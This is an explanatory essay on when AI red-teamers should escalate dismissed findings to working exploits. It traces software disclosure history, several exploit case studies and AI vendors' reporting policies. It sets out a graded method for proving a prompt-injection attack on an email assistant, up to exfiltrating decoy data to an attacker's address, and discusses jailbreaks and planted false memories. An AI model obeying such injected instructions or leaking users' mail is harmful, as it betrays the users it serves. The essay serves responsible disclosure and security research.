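# Should AI red-teamers escalate to working exploits when developers dismiss their findings?

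## What a red-teamer can do after a finding is dismissed

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. People who do this work are AI red-teamers, and a finding is a flaw that one of them reports to the developer.

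A developer may dismiss a finding by replying that the flaw falls outside the scope of its reporting programme, that the attack is only theoretical, or that the system works as intended, or by never replying. The flaw may still be there, and the red-teamer can either drop the matter or escalate. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, describes doing nothing as perfectly reasonable in many situations. Escalating covers four separate acts: building a working exploit (a demonstration that carries the attack through to its harmful result), showing it to the developer in private, taking the finding to a third party, and publishing the finding.

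### Hired testers and outsiders

Before a hired red team starts work, it and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, what kind of adversary it should imitate and what its legal position is. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI testers adopt this arrangement from cybersecurity. The host grants legal protection and permits publication after a grace period, while the team stays within the agreed bounds and follows the agreed disclosure policy. If such a host dismisses a finding, the team still has someone to contact, a contract and a date after which it may publish.

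An outsider who tests a released product through an ordinary customer account has only the protections the developer chose to publish, and there may be none. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Sinha and colleagues add that leading providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research, which is why some people have proposed a safe harbor, a promise or law that would protect it.

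Outsiders also overlook existing reporting channels. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one to use for a given flaw. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme; content violations are reported elsewhere. Some good reports are probably dismissed because they were sent to the wrong channel.

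### Security flaws and unsafe behaviour

A security flaw lets someone do what the system's owner never permitted, such as read private data or take the service down. The CVE programme keeps a public catalogue of these flaws and gives each one an identifier, called a CVE, which security tools use to find affected software. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

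Unsafe model behaviour often falls outside that definition. For example, a model that ranks job applicants lower because of their surnames has not leaked data or crashed a system. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the word "flaw" for such cases, meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues use the same word for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The difference matters when a developer replies that the behaviour is intended. If the developer's own documents set the standard, the developer can largely prevent a behaviour from counting as a flaw by documenting it. This is harder when the standard includes implicit policies. Cattell and colleagues also want an independent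 panel to settle disputes, and would expand the scope to cover common uses that the developer did not foresee.

These disputes constantly involve two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows them. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more widely and call the hidden kind "indirect".) A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection, but people confuse the two, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most commonly declare jailbreaks and hallucinations out of scope, and most consistently accept reports about data access, authorisation and model extraction. A red-teamer who calls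 a prompt injection that steals email a "jailbreak" therefore risks having the report dismissed.

### Levels of proof

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and summarises its customers' email and can send replies. A common suspicion about such a product is that it may obey instructions a stranger has put in an incoming message. A red-teamer could support that suspicion with five levels of evidence.

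1. A written claim. The red-teamer writes to the developer that the assistant seems not to separate its user's wishes from text in the mail, so a stranger could steer it. This costs nobody anything. It is also easy to wave away, because the developer can answer that some filter further along would catch the attack.
2. A reproducible transcript. The red-teamer gives the assistant the text of a mock email, and the summary comes back with an odd word that the mock email told it to include. In 20 attempts the word appears 14 times. The red-teamer sends the full log, with the date, the model version and the settings.
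3. A proof of concept on the tester's own account. This is the smallest demonstration that the flaw is real, made to do no harm. The red-teamer opens two accounts and sends a message from one to the other. The receiving assistant, whose user wanted only a summary, marks an unrelated message as important because the incoming mail told it to.
4. An end-to-end exploit. Still using only their own accounts, the red-teamer puts a decoy document full of made-up figures in the receiving mailbox. The assistant sends the figures to an outside address that the red-teamer controls. This is a working exploit, although the only thing it has stolen is a decoy.
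5. Use against a live system or other people's data. The red-teamer sends the message to a stranger, or to one of the developer's employees, and real mail comes out.

A transcript has to prove more in AI than in ordinary software because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a simple method for getting past the filter every time is worth reporting. That is why the 14 out of 20 matters more than the odd word. The date and version matter because most consumer models run on the developer's servers, so users cannot see when the version changes, and nobody outside can reproduce the problem after a fix. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access route and location,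 yet most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

A proof of concept that marks a message shows that a stranger's text can cause an action. A working exploit would also show that data can get out, which a confirmation box or an outgoing filter might still prevent. A developer who calls the finding "theoretical" may be relying on those safeguards. The standard severity score in software security accounts for this difference. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a flaw's temporal score is its base score multiplied by several factors, one of which is the maturity of the exploit code.

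Official guidance does not support exploiting live systems beyond what is needed to confirm a vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* says people should test only on accounts they own or have permission to use. They must stop once they have established that a vulnerability exists, and must never take data out. A proof-of-concept exploit is optional. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies allows exploits only to the extent necessary to confirm a vulnerability. In July 2026, CISA repeated that limit for software suppliers in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies.

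So the stranger's mailbox is off limits, while the decoy is a less clear case. Read literally, the CERT/CC template would forbid moving even made-up figures. But the amount of exploitation needed to confirm a flaw depends partly on what the developer will accept as confirmation, and a developer who has called a proof of concept theoretical has not accepted it. The weakness of this argument is that a red-teamer could use it to treat any refusal as permission to go further.

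The levels are largely the same for jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A transcript in which the model gives the forbidden answer already contains the harmful result, so a red-teamer can start with a less harmful demonstration only by choosing a milder question.

### Four acts under one word

Software security has established terms for who learns of a flaw and when. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Full disclosure means publishing everything whether or not a fix exists. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, it typically includes proof-of-concept exploit code, and some finders give the vendor no warning. Limited disclosure means withholding the code or other technical details but telling users enough to protect themselves. A coordinator,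 such as CERT/CC, is a neutral body that passes reports between finders and developers. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for reports within a stated scope.

CERT/CC reduces the disclosure process to two questions that everyone who knows about a flaw keeps asking: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. Building a working exploit falls under the first question, because it doesn't tell anyone else about the flaw. The risks are that testing can break something, expose somebody's data or breach the terms of service, and that someone could steal the finished exploit from the red-teamer's computer.

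Showing the exploit to the developer in private adds little danger of that kind, since the developer already has the report and is best placed to use the evidence. The red-teamer can still present it badly, because a demonstration that comes with a request for money looks like extortion. CERT/CC's template forbids reporters to demand payment outside a bounty programme.

A third party might be a coordinator, a regulator, a business that has deployed the product or another developer with the same problem. Each additional party may be able to act on the finding but may also leak it, and CISA warns that secrecy is more likely to fail when many participants share it. A particular reason to tell more parties about an AI flaw is that it can affect many models. Sinha and colleagues recount that OpenAI patched a flaw after researchers told it about a way to extract training data from its models, but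 Google later released models with the same vulnerability. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route each report to every organisation subscribed to the affected model. Even professionals can struggle to find the right recipient. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training models, and had no obvious vendor to notify.

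Publishing the finding is the only step that nobody can undo, and it informs attackers and customers at the same time. It may also be the only way for ordinary customers of the email assistant to learn that they should switch it off.

A red-teamer can do any of these without the others. They can take a transcript to a coordinator without building an exploit, publish a warning that leaves out the method, or build the exploit and show it only to the developer. Within a single case, some of these acts may be justified and others not. For the email assistant, a decoy test may be easy to defend, while publishing the text of the malicious message would be reckless. For a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, producing the full proof may be the worst of the four, and telling a government body that the weakness exists may be the least troubling.

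### The case for escalating and the case against

The case for escalation starts with the risk that a dismissed flaw may still work in a product whose users have not heard of it. CERT/CC notes that adversaries can discover the flaw whatever the red-teamer does, and CISA doubts for the same reason that long secrecy lowers risk. The developer may also be wrong to dismiss the finding. CERT/CC has seen makers of internet-connected devices drastically underestimate how hostile the environment for their products is, and it expects similar optimism about AI systems. A working exploit is better evidence against a mistaken judgement than another letter. If the developer ignores the exploit too, the red-teamer could publish the finding. Supporters of full disclosure hold that publication lets customers defend themselves, demand action or buy something else, and lets other researchers check the claim.

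However, attackers may never exploit many of these flaws, and a red-teamer who finishes an exploit does part of an attacker's work. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until a remedy arrives. In AI, that may take a long time. Sinha and colleagues write that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix, and that more than a decade of study has brought little progress against the doctored images that fool image classifiers. Public pressure can't produce a patch that nobody knows how to write, though it may lead to other safeguards. The red-teamer may also be mistaken. Cattell and colleagues describe reports that seem damning but reveal no real flaw, and that erode trust in a system that works. When a flaw could lead to deaths, CERT/CC accepts that it may be prudent to withhold a report indefinitely,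 until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems, as long as there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw or that adversaries know about it.

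## How software security came to accept working exploits

At first, someone who found a flaw in a program told its vendor and nobody else. After 1988 the finder could also write to CERT/CC, whose staff checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) argued in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, because a vendor could prevent publication by never writing a fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years. Vendors sometimes threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared people who had announced a flaw, even when they withheld the details.

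System administrators also found that CERT/CC's advisories contained too little detail to act on. In *Pro Disclosure*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Corey (1994) took up another subscriber's complaint. CERT/CC listed the vendors that had a patch but did not explain the bug, so people running another version of the same code could not tell whether they were at risk.

Bugtraq started in 1993 as an open forum where anyone could describe or read about a flaw. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) defended that openness. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which by then ran the list. He argued that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it. Attackers had sometimes held exploits for months or years before the vendor knew of the flaw, and other exploits had surfaced between the report and the patch. He concluded that customers were better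 off knowing about a flaw they could not yet patch than being exposed without knowing.

This is a good argument for telling customers that a flaw exists, but a weaker one for giving everyone the means to exploit it. Rauch argued that publishing exploits did little damage, citing a recent flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. An exploit had become public while millions of machines were vulnerable, and attackers had hit relatively few of them. Less than two years later, the Code Red worm spread across the internet through another published flaw in IIS.

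Bugtraq's subscribers also disagreed about exploit code. Hobbit (1994), in *just what is full disclosure...?*, complained that any idiot could run a ready-made script and that the script alone didn't explain the problem. Hobbit preferred a description that pointed to the faulty lines and left readers to work out the exploit themselves. According to Rauch, people who posted flaws often included exploits, but more often included workarounds and homemade patches, and many told the vendor first.

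### "Theoretical"

The strongest reason for writing exploits was that vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as theoretical. In the 1990s the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, quoted Microsoft on their website as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical". Below the quote they put their slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

Nobody has established which vulnerability Microsoft meant. Former members of the group tried to reconstruct the story for OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!* (2017), a blog post from a database of software flaws. Weld Pond remembered a Microsoft spokesperson dismissing a flaw and the group writing an exploit in reply, and he dated the slogan to about 1995. Mudge (Peiter Zatko) traced it to a magazine article in which Microsoft called the group's password cracker a theoretical risk, but the cracker came out in 1997, after Weld Pond's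 date for the slogan. Mudge also recalled an earlier dispute with Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail. Mudge once published a Sendmail exploit with a note at the top saying Allman had told him to his face that the version had no such bugs.

The password cracker L0phtCrack is better documented. It recovered passwords from the scrambled versions stored on a Windows NT machine. Lange (1997), in *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, asked Microsoft about this kind of attack. The company replied that an attacker would need an administrator's password to get the file that held the scrambled passwords, and that strong passwords would defeat the guessing. Mudge answered that an ordinary PC could try every combination in three days. The L0pht also announced that the next version of L0phtCrack would not need administrator rights. Microsoft's marketing director for Windows NT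 called that claim unsubstantiated.

Version 1.5 appeared in July 1997 and worked on logins captured as they crossed the network, so it needed no administrator rights. *Backward Compatibility Keeps NT 5.0 Vulnerable* (Swoyer, 1997) explained that Windows NT still supported older machines with a scheme that split each password into two seven-character pieces, which an attacker could guess separately. With 36 possible characters, guessing a 14-character password as a whole would take up to 36¹⁴ guesses, or about 6 sextillion. Guessing the two pieces separately takes at most 2 × 36⁷, or about 157 billion.

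Microsoft responded to the demonstration. In *L0phtcrack 1.5* (1997), the announcement on Bugtraq, Mudge wrote that Microsoft now had a fix based on the group's information, though he knew of no site that could deploy it widely. Swoyer likewise found that administrators could switch off the old scheme, but anyone who still depended on an older type of server could not use the fix. The L0pht had answered Microsoft's objection, but Microsoft still could not protect everyone without breaking older systems.

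Another L0pht exploit led to an offer of cooperation from Microsoft. In *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), an oral history of the group, Weld Pond described a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 that let a web page take over a visitor's computer. The group set up a page that only froze the visitor's processor, which was enough to show that a stranger's instructions would run. But Dildog, the member who found the flaw, also published the full exploit in his advisory. Microsoft eventually emailed to propose that the L0pht send it such information first and publish after Microsoft had written a patch. Weld Pond remembered this as the first coordinated disclosure. That is hard to verify, but Microsoft did make its offer after the group had shown that it would publish anyway.

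Vendors sometimes had reason to push back. In June 1998 Schneier announced that he had broken Microsoft's version of a protocol for private networks. Oakes (1998), in *Windows NT Security Under Fire*, reported that Microsoft called the weaknesses theoretical, already known or already fixed. Schneier admitted he had not known about some of the updates when he ran his tests. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows NT security, said people had discussed most of the flaws before and Schneier had tested some and proved they existed. Cooper also said it typically took publicity to get Microsoft to release a fix.

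### The first deadlines

By 2000, people who found vulnerabilities were arguing with vendors about how much warning a vendor deserved. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher who called himself rain forest puppy (2000) told Bugtraq that he was tired of vendors replying that they had never had a chance to respond, or that he had broken some unwritten standard about notice. He wrote down the rules he would follow and invited others to copy them. That October he announced a second version, which he described as less strict about time and stricter about communication.

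Under *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, a vendor had five working days to answer the finder's email. People often misread this as five days to write a patch. A vendor that replied and then sent an update at least every five working days could expect as much time as it reasonably needed. If it went silent, the finder could publish. The finder had to help the vendor reproduce the problem and could not ask for anything that might look like extortion. The policy also rejected announcing a flaw without the details, because in rain forest puppy's experience this only led other people to rediscover it, and they might not follow any rules.

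RFPolicy dealt well with vendors that did not reply, but less well with vendors that disputed a finding. Under the policy, a vendor that promptly answers "this is not a flaw" has communicated. The finder should delay disclosure if the vendor gives feasible reasons, but a vendor that sees nothing to fix will not ask for a delay.

CERT/CC (2000) had announced a rule for this case eight days before the second RFPolicy appeared. From 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, so a vendor could no longer prevent publication by refusing to fix a flaw. If the vendor disputed the finding, CERT/CC would publish the vendor's view as well. It would publish sooner when attackers were already using a flaw, and later when the repair meant changing a standard or the core of an operating system.

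CERT/CC gave two reasons for its 45-day deadline. It said that 45 days was already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. But it also said that finders who saw no responsible route to publication often felt they had to publish on their own to coerce the vendor. This was close to Schneier's complaint about the old system, which CERT/CC itself had run. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability team, told ZDNet (*CERT to disclose software flaws*, 2000) that the industry was moving away from polar extremes. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline.

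CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits because it had found that few people could benefit from them compared with the number malicious users would harm.

### Culp and Schneier on published exploits

In 2001 a series of worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the security community for helping their writers in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws without regard to how people would use them. He named five worms and said each had used flaws for which such instructions were widely available. In some cases the worm's writer had copied the published exploit code and even the file names.

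Culp then disputed the three benefits that supporters claimed. He argued that administrators could protect themselves by installing the patch and didn't need an exploit, much as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said exploits hadn't frightened customers into patching either, because when the worms struck, few people had installed fixes that had been out for as much as a year. He also argued that vendors would become less open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

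The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. Marcus Ranum had made a similar argument to Culp's in *the network police blotter*, writing that disclosure in the name of security was helping "script-kiddies", unskilled attackers using other people's tools, make many people miserable. Ranum also doubted that publishing details taught programmers much, because most of the holes attackers were using were of familiar kinds.

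Schneier replied to Culp in November 2001 and conceded much of his argument. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time that rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. He called the area under this curve the window of exposure and wanted to make it as small as possible. Publishing an exploit increases the danger immediately, but Schneier argued that it also brings the patch sooner, and that without public pressure the danger could last for years.

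Schneier explained that a written description would not put enough pressure on vendors. A vendor can deny that the flaw is real if the description is vague, or call it theoretical if the researcher gives the science without any code. He cited the recent case of Niels Ferguson, who had found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and customers had to decide whom to trust. Schneier added that demonstration code is the only way to check whether a vendor's patch works.

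Schneier also set limits. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice before publishing and then keep to the date. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws were hard to fix and exploiting them would cause serious harm. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, but he defended code written to demonstrate a flaw. He admitted the line between the two was blurry. L0phtCrack had begun as a hacker's tool, and by 2001 administrators could buy a version for testing their own networks.

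Culp and Schneier were largely talking about different situations. The vendors in Culp's examples had accepted the flaws and issued patches long before the worms arrived, so his evidence counts against leaving exploit code in public after the vendor has acted. It has little bearing on a vendor that refuses to act, which was Schneier's concern. Neither objected to showing the vendor an exploit in private. Culp expected finders to inform the vendor and work with it until the patch was ready.

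### Ninety days

The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a team Google set up in July 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then published its report, often with demonstration code. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that customers would suffer because Google had insisted on its deadline.

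The following month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way. It described 90 days as a compromise between CERT/CC's 45 and the 120 allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. It also reported that vendors had fixed 85% of its 154 resolved bugs within the deadline. Most vendors could therefore meet the deadline, but the figure doesn't show how fast they would have fixed the bugs without one. AI tools that find flaws quickly have since put these periods under pressure.

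Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats*, a history based on dozens of interviews, that hackers of the 1990s became employable security experts partly by negotiating how to publish flaws openly, and partly through publicity stunts and work with the press. CERT/CC wrote in 2017 that most traditional vendors and researchers had settled into a reasonable rhythm of giving the vendor some time before publication. But its staff often had to repeat decades-old arguments with vendors new to the industry, who had just received their first report and seemed to go through something like the stages of grief, beginning with denial.

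The security profession came to accept a working exploit as evidence to show the vendor and, after a deadline, as part of many public reports. It never fully accepted handing out finished attack tools, and it did not accept trying an exploit on strangers. Trying exploits on strangers was the central issue in two well-known cases from 2012 and 2013.

### Demonstrations on other people's accounts

In March 2012, Egor Homakov, a Russian programmer, objected to a feature of Ruby on Rails, a free toolkit for building websites. The feature, called mass assignment, copies the fields of a submitted form into a database record, including any fields the visitor has added. A visitor could use it to become an administrator of a carelessly built site (Errata Security, 2012). The Rails developers rejected his report. They knew about the behaviour and thought the people building each site should guard against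 it. Errata Security pointed out that removing the feature would make Rails harder to use and instantly break most existing sites.

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, had built its site with Rails and also hosted Rails' own code. On 4 March, Homakov used the flaw to give himself access to the Rails project's account on GitHub and added a file to the project. According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), he did this at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time, and the company released a fix at 9:53. It suspended him as soon as it noticed the intrusion. GitHub later found that he had entered three accounts, two of them apparently as proofs of concept, and it began an audit of all its code.

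GitHub had not dismissed this finding, though the story is often told as one of a company that ignored a warning. GitHub wrote in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Homakov had privately reported a different vulnerability two days earlier and that it had worked with him to fix it. He exploited the new one without reporting it. *Hacking Rails (and GitHub)*, a contemporary guide to the affair, lists one post in which Homakov wrote that he felt ignored and another in which he said he was disappointed to be suspended. GitHub decided that he had meant no harm and restored his account. Before the end of the month, the Rails developers changed the default settings so that new sites would accept only the fields their builders had listed.

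Homakov got what he wanted from Rails, though he was briefly suspended. The Rails developers already knew how the feature worked, but the exploit embarrassed them by showing that even a skilled team could get the protection wrong. He could have made the same point without entering anyone's account, by reporting the hole to GitHub and writing about it after the fix.

Khalil Shreateh's dispute with Facebook in August 2013 began with a misunderstanding. Shreateh, a Palestinian computer science graduate, had found a way to post on any Facebook user's page, even that of a stranger who had blocked such posts. He reported it through Facebook's bug bounty programme with a link to a post he had made on the page of Sarah Goodin, a college friend of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg. The employee who opened the link saw an error because Goodin shared her posts only with friends. After another exchange,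 the employee replied that this was not a bug.

Shreateh then posted on Zuckerberg's own page and apologized for invading his privacy. A Facebook engineer contacted him within minutes to ask for details. The company temporarily disabled Shreateh's account and fixed the flaw, but refused to pay him a bounty, which would have been at least $500, because he had tested the flaw on real users without their consent. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's chief security officer, admitted that his team had been too hasty and dismissive, but he would not change the rule about payment. Other security researchers thought this unfair and raised more than $10,000 for Shreateh.

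In this case, Facebook did need a better demonstration. It offered test accounts to researchers, and a video of one test account posting on another's page would probably have settled the matter. Facebook should also have asked for more detail before it rejected the report. But Shreateh used the bug on a stranger's account before the rejection as well as after it, so the rejection doesn't explain everything he did.

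### Demonstrations on the researcher's own equipment

In 2013, the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of the steering and brakes of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, using a laptop plugged into the car. DARPA, the US military research agency, funded the work, and they published their methods and tools. Toyota and Ford replied that the attack required physical access, and Toyota said it focused on preventing attacks from outside the vehicle. Miller and Valasek spent two years answering that objection.

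The objection was reasonable, since a person sitting in a car can already do a lot of damage to it. Miller and Valasek therefore looked for a way to hack a car remotely. They studied the wireless connections of many models, bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and found they could reach it over the mobile phone network. They began telling its maker, Fiat Chrysler, about the problem in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

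Five days later *Wired* published an article by Andy Greenberg, who had driven the Jeep on a motorway in St Louis while the two researchers cut its transmission from a house miles away. On 24 July Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile network Sprint also blocked the route the attack had used. Fiat Chrysler still maintained that such an attack took unusual skill and prolonged physical access to a vehicle, and it criticised the researchers for planning to publish technical details. They published them but left out how to rewrite a chip's software, which anyone repeating the attack would have to work out for themselves.

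An earlier discovery offers a rough comparison. In 2010, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington found that they could take over a General Motors car remotely. They told the company privately and did not name it in their papers. *Wired* later reported that General Motors took almost five years to fully protect the affected cars. The company had fewer ways to update cars remotely in 2010, so the secrecy may account for only part of the delay.

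Miller and Valasek owned the Jeep and Greenberg had agreed to drive it, but the drivers behind him had not consented to the risk when it slowed down on the motorway with a lorry approaching. Many security professionals condemned the stunt for that reason, and the same exploit on a closed track would have proved as much about the car. The researchers paid for the vehicle and gave up a great deal of time, but their careers did not suffer, and Uber hired both of them within weeks.

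Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, ran a much safer demonstration in 2019. He had found that any web page could join a Mac user to a Zoom video call, often with the camera on. Zoom had installed a small web server on each Mac to save users a click, and the server remained after users removed the program. Leitschuh reported this on 26 March and gave Zoom 90 days to fix it. The company treated the server as a deliberate feature. Near the deadline it adopted a partial fix he had suggested as a stopgap, and he soon found ways around it.

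Leitschuh published his findings on 8 July, with a page on which readers could test their own computers. Zoom at first defended the server as a legitimate solution to a poor user experience. The next day it released an update that removed the server, and on 10 July Apple deleted it from Macs without waiting for users to act. Leitschuh had turned down a bounty because Zoom would have required him to keep quiet even after a fix.

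Zoom had understood the exploit for weeks before the publicity. The change between 8 and 10 July was that more customers knew about the server and could object to it. In the Jeep case, the exploit mattered more because it disproved a specific claim about physical access. Both cases led to larger repairs than Facebook's, and neither depended on breaking into a stranger's account.

### Failures that few people remember

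All four cases ended in a fix, which makes them a poor sample. People retell these stories because the exploit worked and the target was famous. A researcher whose exploit is also dismissed has much less to tell, and a researcher facing legal threats may be advised by a lawyer to say nothing. Attackers who copy a published exploit do not usually reveal where they got it. Researchers trying to estimate the effects of disclosure have therefore counted patches and attacks across many flaws.

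One failure became known because it lasted so long. In March 2001 Josh Buchbinder, a hacker who called himself Sir Dystic, published code for an attack on the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a patch seven and a half years later, according to *Microsoft's "Dead Cow" Patch Was 7 Years In the Making*, a post by narramissic on the technology site Slashdot. Microsoft said an earlier fix would have broken its customers' network applications, but attackers had the code for all of that time.

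## Working out why the developer dismissed the finding

A better exploit would not have persuaded Microsoft to patch against Sir Dystic's attack sooner, because Microsoft objected to the side effects of a fix. L0phtCrack 1.5 was more useful, because it disproved a factual claim about administrator rights. A working exploit can settle whether an attack works and what an attacker would gain from it, but it helps little when the developer agrees about both and still doesn't want to fix the flaw.

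The developer's reply may not make the objection clear. HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations, has a status called "informative" for reports that contain useful information but need no security action. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and sorted the reasons for rejecting those about information leaks, a common type. It listed 12 kinds of reason under "informative" alone, including that nobody could reproduce the problem, that it was out of scope, that the risk was low and that the system was meant to work that way. A red-teamer who gets this label should ask which reason applies before doing any more work.

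### What AI vendors agree to accept

The best evidence on AI companies' stated rules is a study of 264 companies by Piao and colleagues. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists, then looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what these policies said about AI into 422 passages, sorted them by theme and counted how often a policy accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

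| Flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope | Share in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. These shares include only vendors that mentioned the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions among 264 companies, so it is not the chance that a given vendor will accept a report.

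The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 "proactive" because these companies tell people how to report AI flaws, even if only through a separate, unpaid channel. Another 115 were "silent" because their policies don't mention AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", a slightly misleading label, since 96 of them had no reporting channel and only seven refused AI reports outright. A silent policy doesn't amount to refusal either. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was in the silent group but had already patched flaws involving prompt injection.

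The study covers companies' written rules, and their staff may decide individual cases differently. It also leaves out private bounty programmes. Its data end in August 2025, and the rules change quickly. That October, Google started a separate bounty for AI flaws, and according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google managers admitted that the scope of the company's AI rewards had not always been clear.

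The reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws are the most useful data for a red-teamer deciding whether to build an exploit. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four called the risk low and two said they could not patch the problem. A good demonstration could answer the objections about impact and reproducibility, which are 13 of the 26, and might answer some of those about low risk. It would not answer the nine about expected behaviour or problems the vendor could not patch.

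### Out of scope, or "safety, not security"

A flaw outside a programme's scope may still be serious, and the red-teamer can sometimes bring it into scope by describing its result. Piao and colleagues found that vendors accepted AI flaws most consistently when their policies defined the flaws by the damage done, such as access to another customer's data, and less consistently when the policies named a technique. Some policies also make exceptions, so a red-teamer told that a flaw is out of scope may be able to get it considered by sending better evidence. Among the nine vendors that most actively sought AI reports, five would consider an excluded flaw if the reporter showed real harm, and four if the reporter supplied a reproducible case or a strong proof of concept.

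The developer is right to dismiss the finding when the flaw is someone else's to fix. A company that builds its chatbot on another company's model cannot retrain that model, and a more alarming exploit won't change that. It should still forward the report to the supplier or tell the red-teamer who the supplier is.

"Safety, not security" is a narrower objection. The developer accepts that the model misbehaved but denies that this put anyone's system or data at risk, as OpenAI did in 2024 when a researcher reported that he could plant false memories in ChatGPT. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is a feature that people can misuse and that needs protections around it. Google also gave Piao and colleagues' study one of its clearest reasons for excluding jailbreaks,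 which is that they affect only the user's own session.

The red-teamer can answer this by showing that a stranger can cause the behaviour and that it changes the victim's account or exposes the victim's data. An exploit between two of the red-teamer's own accounts would be enough. But if the finding really is about harmful output, an exploit is the wrong kind of evidence. Someone who thinks a model marks down job applicants for their surnames needs to run many pairs of applications that differ only in surname and count how often the results differ.

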